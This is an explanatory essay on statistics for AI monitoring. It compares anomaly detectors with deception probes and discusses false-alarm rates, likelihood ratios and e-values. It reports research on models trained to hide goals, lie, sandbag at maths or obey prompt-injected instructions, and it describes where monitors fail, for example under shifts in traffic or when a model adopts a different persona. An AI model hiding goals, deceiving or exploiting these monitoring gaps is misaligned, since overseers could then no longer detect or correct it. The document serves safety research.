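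The Antarctic ozone hole is a well-known example of flagged data that supposedly went unread, but *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a different account from inside NASA. In the popular version, NASA's software rejected very low satellite readings of ozone, and nobody looked at them until British scientists reported the loss in May 1985.

Their software estimated ozone by comparing satellite readings with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead). It flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. In June 1984, when the team processed the readings for September and October 1983, the software rejected a large amount of data over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

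The scientists then looked for ground measurements to check the satellite against. The South Pole station had mistakenly reported ozone values about twice as high, presumably because of an operator's mistake, which made the satellite look wrong. Correct data arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite's low readings. That December the team submitted a summary for a conference, and it presented its map in August 1985, three months after the British paper.

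Not everyone agrees that NASA was so alert. A reader comment under *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) quotes an interview with Joseph Farman, the lead author of the British paper, who recalled that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of its October data with nobody looking at it. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls an earlier opportunity. In the winter of 1978, while working for a NASA contractor, he plotted where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One type of failure, ozone below a lower limit, occurred mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed his plots for most of an hour without resolving what they meant.

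Gavin largely supports the NASA account and links to the summary the team submitted, though he dates the start of processing to August 1984 and puts the cutoff at 180 units. He writes that the scientists noticed a large increase in the number of flagged readings, so the count was useful even though individual readings were hard to interpret. Farman acknowledged that NASA had at least kept the rejected values, which allowed scientists to go back to them. A developer who keeps a log should therefore also track the number of flags and have a reliable way to check a sudden increase. Faulty reference measurements caused most of the delay in 1984.

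### Checking cases that raised no alarm

A developer can ask reviewers to check a random sample of interactions that raised no alarm. This can reveal a danger that doesn't affect the score, if the reviewers recognise it. It works well if the danger is more common than anyone thought. If 1% of interactions were dangerous, checking 50 a day would find one about every two days.

Random review works poorly for rare dangers. If 20 in a million interactions were dangerous, the same reviewer would come across one about every 1,000 days. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 randomly chosen interactions would still be compatible with a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 dangerous interactions a day.

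Checking interactions just below the threshold is faster. In the example, about 950 harmless interactions and 1.4 dangerous ones a day fall between the thresholds for 50 and 1,000 false alarms. Checking 50 of these a day would find a dangerous one about every two weeks, but it would double the reviewer's workload and find only dangerous interactions that score fairly high.

The developer can also plant known anomalies among the reviewer's cases, which shows how often the reviewer misses them and may help the reviewer stay alert. Airports in many countries do this by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among similar L shapes, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. ("Probe" here means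 a planted trial, not a classifier.) The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one block or scattered throughout the task. False alarms remained rare and did not change significantly.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter was proportional to how often the researchers planted it. In a third, eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention towards shapes with similar features but did not make them inspect more items. A reviewer who sees planted backdoors every day may therefore get better at spotting backdoors without getting better at spotting anything unforeseen.

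Results from other studies are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers per scan achieve. Planted cases also take up review time, so a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, five of them planted, has only 45 left for actual alarms.

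### Fixing the threshold before deployment

Before deployment, a developer can commit to keeping the threshold fixed, even if people later complain about false alarms. In the example, keeping α at 0.1% means paying for 21 reviewers or for a second review by a model. Without either, the backlog grows by 950 alarms a day, and choosing which ones to read in effect raises the threshold. If the model's users start doing something new and harmless, a fixed threshold may also produce many more false alarms than the developer planned for.

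A less rigid commitment would let the developer change the threshold, but only after measuring power on planted anomalies at both the old and new settings. If the developer planted 400 independent anomalies like the danger in the example, the omnibus test would catch about 34 at α = 0.1% and about 7 at α = 0.005%. The person approving the change could then weigh the lost detections against the 950 false alarms avoided each day. However, building that many independent anomalies would take a lot of work.

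## How does the evidence compare with that from probes for a named concept?

The likelihood ratio of an alarm, π/α (power divided by false-alarm rate), lets us compare the evidence from probes and hypothesis-free detectors. Researchers can estimate both π and α for a probe because they have labelled examples of the concept. For a hypothesis-free detector, they can estimate only α from normal data, so they know only that the ratio is at most 1/α.

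### The most an alarm can be worth

Power cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm cannot exceed 1/α. This limit matters most when the danger is rare. If one interaction in 50,000 is dangerous, even a detector that never misses needs an α of 0.002% or lower for an alarm to bring the odds up to even. A conformal threshold that strict requires about 50,000 normal cases. If each case is a whole model and the developer has 20 harmless training runs, α cannot go below 1/21. An alarm then multiplies the odds by at most 21, so a model with prior odds of 1 to 99 still has less than an 18% chance of being dangerous.

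Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, call power divided by the significance level (π/α) the rejection ratio and want scientists to report it when they design an experiment. Their example comes from genetics, where early studies linking genes to diseases often failed to replicate. In 2007, a consortium of geneticists assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a power of 50%, and wanted odds of 10 to 1 after a positive result. That requires a rejection ratio of a million, so they set α at 0.00005%. They reported 21 associations, and later studies replicated virtually all of them. The calculation needed a figure for power, which the builders of a hypothesis-free detector do not have.

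An overseer who knows the p-value of an observation knows more than that it raised an alarm. But a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the likelihood ratio is 100. Vovk derived a much lower limit in 1993, which Sellke, Bayarri and Berger generalised in 2001:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (−e · p · ln p)

| p-value | 1/p | Upper bound on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8 |
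| 0.001 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 400 |

On normal data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. The derivation of the formula assumes that when the danger is present, their density is ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1. Because the density on normal data is 1, this density is also the likelihood ratio at p. It is low if ξ is close to 1, because the p-values are still spread almost evenly, and also if ξ is close to 0, because nearly all of them are far smaller than the one observed. The density at p is highest when ξ is −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives the bound.

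The bound holds for p-values below about 0.37 (1/e) if two conditions are met. First, p-values on normal data must be uniformly distributed, which may not hold if the data contain benign novelty. Second, when the danger is present, p-values must be increasingly concentrated towards 0. For example, the share of p-values below 0.01 that are also below 0.005 must be larger than the share of those below 0.1 that are also below 0.05.

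Some dangers do not meet the second condition. If a danger shifts a normally distributed measurement by a fixed amount and the detector reacts only to high values, the likelihood ratio at p = 0.01 can reach 15. Bayarri and colleagues discuss an HIV vaccine trial with a p-value of 0.02, for which the bound is 4.7. The likelihood ratio was 4.0 for the range of effects the study team had considered plausible, and 8.35 for the single most favourable effect size. Both are far below 50, the figure a reader might infer from the p-value.

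The bound also does not apply to a conformal p-value at its minimum of 1/(n + 1). That value means only that the score was higher than all n normal scores, so the looser limit of n + 1 applies.

### E-values

Statisticians increasingly express evidence against a null hypothesis as an e-value, a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor makes no profit on average, so a payout of $100 is strong evidence against it. A detector that raises an alarm when the e-value reaches 100 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, because payouts of $100 or more in over 1% of normal cases would push the average above $1.

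*E-values* (2019) explains that when both hypotheses are fully specified, their likelihood ratio is an e-value. In Christensen's example, the likelihood ratios of the four outcomes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 90, and they average exactly 1 under normal behaviour. Conversely, an e-value that averages exactly 1 on normal data is the likelihood ratio for its own implicit alternative. E-values therefore still need an alternative, and the analyst must choose it before seeing the data.

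*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) shows which functions turn a p-value into an e-value. A decreasing function of p works if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One example is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 at p = 0.01, 16 at 0.001 and 50 at 0.0001. The corresponding upper bounds of 8, 53 and 400 are not e-values, because they come from choosing the most favourable ξ after seeing p.

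New kinds of harmless text are a problem here too. *E-values* notes that a likelihood ratio averaged over several possible null distributions need not be an e-value. Harmless traffic to a language model includes many kinds of text, and an e-value has to average at most 1 on each of them. Builders can check this only for the kinds they have collected.

### Probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

In 2024, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and others had trained to behave deceptively. Johnston and colleagues based their own probe on this work but aimed it at misconceptions, which seemed closer than deception to the faulty rules in their experiment. Their probe discriminated much less well on their quirky models than the original probes had on sleeper agents. A model may follow a faulty rule without representing its answer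 as either a lie or a misconception, in which case a probe for either concept would have little to detect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe for strategic deception. They paired simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the end of each statement so that the classifier could not rely on whether the statement was true.

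*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that this probe originally caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of at least 96. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2%, and the likelihood ratio fell to about 73. That is still strong evidence, but the probe misses about one deceptive response in four, and the small calibration error had made it appear to miss at most one in 25.

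In a larger project at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in which an earlier part of the conversation, or common knowledge, shows whether the assistant's last statement is false. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested the probes on models that deny having a hidden goal. The wording of a denial is not enough to tell whether it is a lie, because a model without the goal could honestly say the same thing.

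In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%, a likelihood ratio of 47. With users on the free tier, the model behaved like the original and the probe flagged 2% of its denials. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have learned nothing from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

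### New kinds of deception

The power of a probe also depends on whether a new case resembles its training data. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms that reasoned privately about a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at maths, but denied it in their answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of power (π) and 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives π − α. The probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.52 on the trained organisms. Its power exceeded its false-alarm rate by 70 percentage points in the first case and by 4 in the second.

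Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would trigger an alarm. If the false-alarm rate was also 1% on the honest answers in these tests, the likelihood ratio fell from about 71 to 5 on the trained organisms. If the rate on the organisms was 10%, the ratio was only 1.4. They also designed a probe that reads the model's activations while it answers whether it has just lied. This probe did better on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which implies a likelihood ratio of 31 if the false-alarm rate was 1% and 4 if it was 10%.

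They then used prompts to produce one of the trained behaviours, hiding a belief about the user's gender. The older probe still did poorly, so it apparently did not generalise to this kind of lie. The newer probe did well, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its problems with the trained version.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these organisms, along with their own Bird Labs model, and got better results. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the organism that does badly at maths. They trained their probes on far more varied data and combined information from several layers and many tokens. However, they set the 2% threshold on the same honest answers they used for testing, so the result does not show that a threshold set in advance would hold.

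"Deception" may be too broad to count as one concept. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes trained on many different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Across ten data sets, the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative had 0.721. Picking the best probe for each data set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On lies told under pressure about known facts, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on examples from the test data set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

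*Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of different kinds of lie, revealed similar gaps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that it found existing detectors consistently fail on some kinds, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. In their own tests on kinds of lie left out of training, larger probes did better, but access to more of the model's layers did not always help. A list of concepts with one entry for "deception" can therefore miss some kinds of lie.

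### From test sets to deployment

Alarms in deployment add up over a conversation or task. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe was applied to one model's activations while that model read transcripts from another. It caught 56.8% of transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Dividing power by the false-alarm rate gives likelihood ratios of 28 and 19, but this mixes power per transcript with a false-alarm rate per turn. If any turn can trigger an alarm, a harmless transcript with ten independent turns has an 18% chance of raising one at the 2% threshold, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 3.

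Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more serious gap between AUROC and power. An agent read tool output containing an attacker's instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of 38 cases. That result is compatible with a power of up to 7.6%, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.5 if the false-alarm rate was as intended. For the main monitors, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao's monitors did better on high-stakes requests, catching 64.2% at an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

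| What the probe or monitor looked for | Power | False-alarm rate | Ratio of an alarm | Ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception, as first reported | at least 96% | 1% | at least 96 | at most 0.04 |
| Strategic deception, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 0.27 |
| Denial of a hidden goal, enterprise customer (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 94% | 2% | 47 | 0.06 |
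| Denial of the same goal, free user | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Falsification by an agent (*AgentDecept*) | 56.8% | 2% per turn | 28 or less | 0.44 or more |
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 64.2% | 5% intended | 13 | 0.38 |
| Obeying an attacker's instructions (Gao) | 0 of 38 | 5% intended | 0 | 1.05 |

Shifts in real traffic can change these figures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, concludes that such shifts remain difficult for probes and language models used as classifiers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates to the model changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, while AUROC hardly moved. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

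The same study compares a targeted check with a hypothesis-free one. The targeted check, which estimates a probe's false-alarm rate on trusted prompts, caught most of the updates that had damaged a probe. The hypothesis-free check, which looks for any change in the distribution, also caught most of them but raised an alarm on about half of the harmless updates. An alarm from the hypothesis-free check can therefore at most about double the odds that an update did damage.

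### How much coverage does a targeted search need?

A targeted search can have excellent probes and still look for the wrong thing. Let c be its coverage, the probability that the real danger is on its list. Let π₁ be its power against dangers on the list and π₀ its power against all others. When a danger is present, the search raises an alarm with probability

cπ₁ + (1 − c)π₀

If a hypothesis-free detector has the same false-alarm rate and a power of π, the two likelihood ratios are equal when this probability equals π. Solving for c gives the break-even coverage:

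c = (π − π₀) / (π₁ − π₀)

In the idealised problem, the targeted search is the bank of d tests, and its list contains every danger that raises one measurement by 5. Suppose the bank flags any other danger only as often as it flags normal data, so that π₀ is 0.1%. The omnibus test has the same power against every danger of total size 5.

| Number of measurements (d) | Omnibus test's power | Bank's power against listed dangers | Break-even coverage |
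|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 8.5% | 77% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.59% | 60% | 0.8% |

With 1,000 measurements, the targeted search gives stronger evidence if there is even a 1% chance that its list includes the danger, but with only ten, the omnibus test is better unless the list is very likely to include it.

The figures measured on language models don't give a clear answer. Johnston and colleagues' best detector had an average power of about 52% on Llama at an α of 1%, converted from AUROC. A probe with 73% power would match that at 71% coverage. But on tasks other than arithmetic, the detector's power was only about 4%, and the probe would match it at about 4% coverage. On arithmetic, the detector's power was nearly 100%, so the probe would do worse even with complete coverage. These figures come from different models and faults, so they illustrate only how much the answer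 depends on the danger.

Going from 10 independent probes to 1,000 reduces the bank's power against a listed danger from 90% to 60%, so the longer list is worthwhile if it raises coverage by more than half, say from 20% to over 30%. If the 1,000 probes are so correlated that they behave like ten independent ones, the bank can use the threshold for ten and keep its power of 90%. But many of the probes then detect nearly the same thing, so their coverage may be little better than that of ten.

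Probes that react to surface features can make a targeted search much less useful. Natarajan and colleagues note that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. If such text raises the bank's actual false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% while the omnibus test's rate stays at 0.1%, the break-even coverage with 1,000 measurements rises from 0.8% to about 8%. If such text instead adds the same number of alarms to both detectors, both likelihood ratios fall but the break-even coverage doesn't change.

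Reacting to a surface feature can also help if that feature accompanies many kinds of danger. For example, a lie detector that actually reacts to misbehaviour in general would have some power against dangers that nobody listed. With 1,000 measurements, the targeted search would be better than the omnibus test at any coverage if π₀ were above 0.59%.

The omnibus test has more of an advantage when dangers shift many features. Suppose each listed danger raises one of 1,000 measurements by 5, while each unlisted danger shifts all 1,000 slightly, with a Euclidean length of 12. Against the unlisted dangers, the omnibus test has 50% power and the bank of probes has 0.3%. The break-even coverage, which is the share of dangers the bank must list to match the omnibus test, therefore rises to about 46%.

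Some evidence suggests that deception affects many features. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. By repeating this, they found 20 directions that encode deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. A probe trained on the right kind of deception can still combine those directions, so the omnibus test has an advantage only when nobody has trained such a probe and the total shift is large.

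### What silence rules out

The absence of an alarm from a targeted search has a likelihood ratio of

[1 − cπ₁ − (1 − c)π₀] / (1 − α)

If the probes never miss a danger on the list and π₀ equals α, this simplifies to 1 − c. A perfect search with 50% coverage can therefore at most halve the odds of danger. The table gives the ratios for the bank of 1,000 tests at three levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Ratio of an alarm | Ratio of silence | Ratio of silence if probes never miss |
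|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 300 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 540 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Even at 10% coverage, an alarm is strong evidence, but silence is almost no evidence. Both depend on the same overall power, so the two detectors break even at the same coverage for alarms and for silence. At that coverage, with 1,000 measurements, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.995 for either detector, so silence from either offers no real reassurance.

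When a hypothesis-free detector of unknown power raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio (the probability of no alarm if the danger is present, divided by the probability if it is absent) can be anywhere from 0 to about 1. It is 0 if the detector would always catch the danger and 1 if the danger does not affect the detector's score. It slightly exceeds 1 if the danger makes alarms rarer than usual. Normal data cannot narrow this range. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms moves the ratio closer to 1 for any danger the detector could have caught.

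Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Reaching 95% from even odds requires a silence ratio of about 0.05. The Bird Labs probe has a ratio close to that, 0.06, with enterprise customers, but only for one goal that the auditors already knew to ask about. If there is only a 50% chance that the auditor's test activates the relevant persona, the ratio rises to about 0.53, so coverage has to include the situation as well as the concept.

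### Several detectors that raise no alarm

Running more detectors can make silence more informative, but their silence ratios can be multiplied only if the detectors err independently, both when the danger is present and when it is not. If they do, three detectors with a silence ratio of 0.55 each have a combined ratio of 0.17, and ten have a combined ratio of about 0.003.

Suppose half of all possible dangers affect the activations and half leave them unchanged. Each detector catches 90% of the dangers that affect the activations, but flags the rest only as often as it flags normal data, which is 1% of the time (α = 1%). Each detector then has a power of 45.5% and a silence ratio of 0.55. If three detectors raise no alarm, dangers that affect the activations are nearly ruled out, but the others are as likely as before. The true combined ratio is 0.50, and it stays there even with ten detectors.

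Detectors on language models tend to share weaknesses, since several that Johnston and colleagues tested succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Their detectors also did best where a linear boundary separated Alice-like and Bob-like prompts well. A linear probe needs the same kind of separation, so the results of an anomaly detector and a probe may not be independent either.

To combine detectors correctly, an overseer needs to know how often the second would miss a danger that the first missed. The overseer can estimate this by running all the detectors on the same planted anomalies. If 40 of 100 anomalies trigger none of the detectors, the combined ratio is about 0.4 for similar dangers, regardless of the product of the separate ratios.

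If two correlated detectors give e-values of 100 and 4, multiplying them to get 400 is not generally valid. Averaging them to get 52 is valid however correlated the detectors are, because the average of several e-values still has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A low e-value is evidence only against the particular danger for which it is the likelihood ratio, so it does not establish safety.

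### From an anomaly to a hidden goal

An alarm from a hypothesis-free detector is evidence that something differs from the reference data. Suppose a detector flags 100 models: 5 by chance, 83 because of harmless training, 10 because of ordinary faults and 2 because of hidden goals. The null hypothesis is false for 95 of them, but only 2% of the flagged models have a hidden goal.

A second test has to distinguish hidden goals from whatever else sets off the first detector. If auditors question the flagged models about the right goal and use a probe with 94% power and a 2% false-alarm rate, an alarm from the probe raises the chance of a hidden goal from 2% to about 49%. If they have only a 50% chance of asking about the right goal, it rises to about 33%. These figures assume that the 2% false-alarm rate holds among harmless models that the first detector has already flagged. Those models are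 unusual, so the probe may flag more of them than it would of other harmless models. If it flags 10% of them, an alarm raises the chance of a hidden goal to only 16%, even when the auditors ask about the right one.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends the reverse arrangement, in which probes filter first and larger language models analyse what the probes flag. This saves computation, but any dangerous interaction the probes miss never reaches the larger models.

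A probe's alarm also needs interpretation. The probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues detect statements that a model believes to be false, not an intention to deceive. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may repeat it as a reflex. They found little evidence that most existing model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. A model could also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it, and a lie detector would then find no lie when the model denied having that goal.

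The first alarm can still help auditors decide what to look for. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. An unusual response can give such an investigation a starting point. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the organism that does badly at maths, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They could supply that example because they already knew the behaviour. An auditor who did not know it might get an example from a hypothesis-free detector, if the detector happened to flag a response that showed the behaviour.
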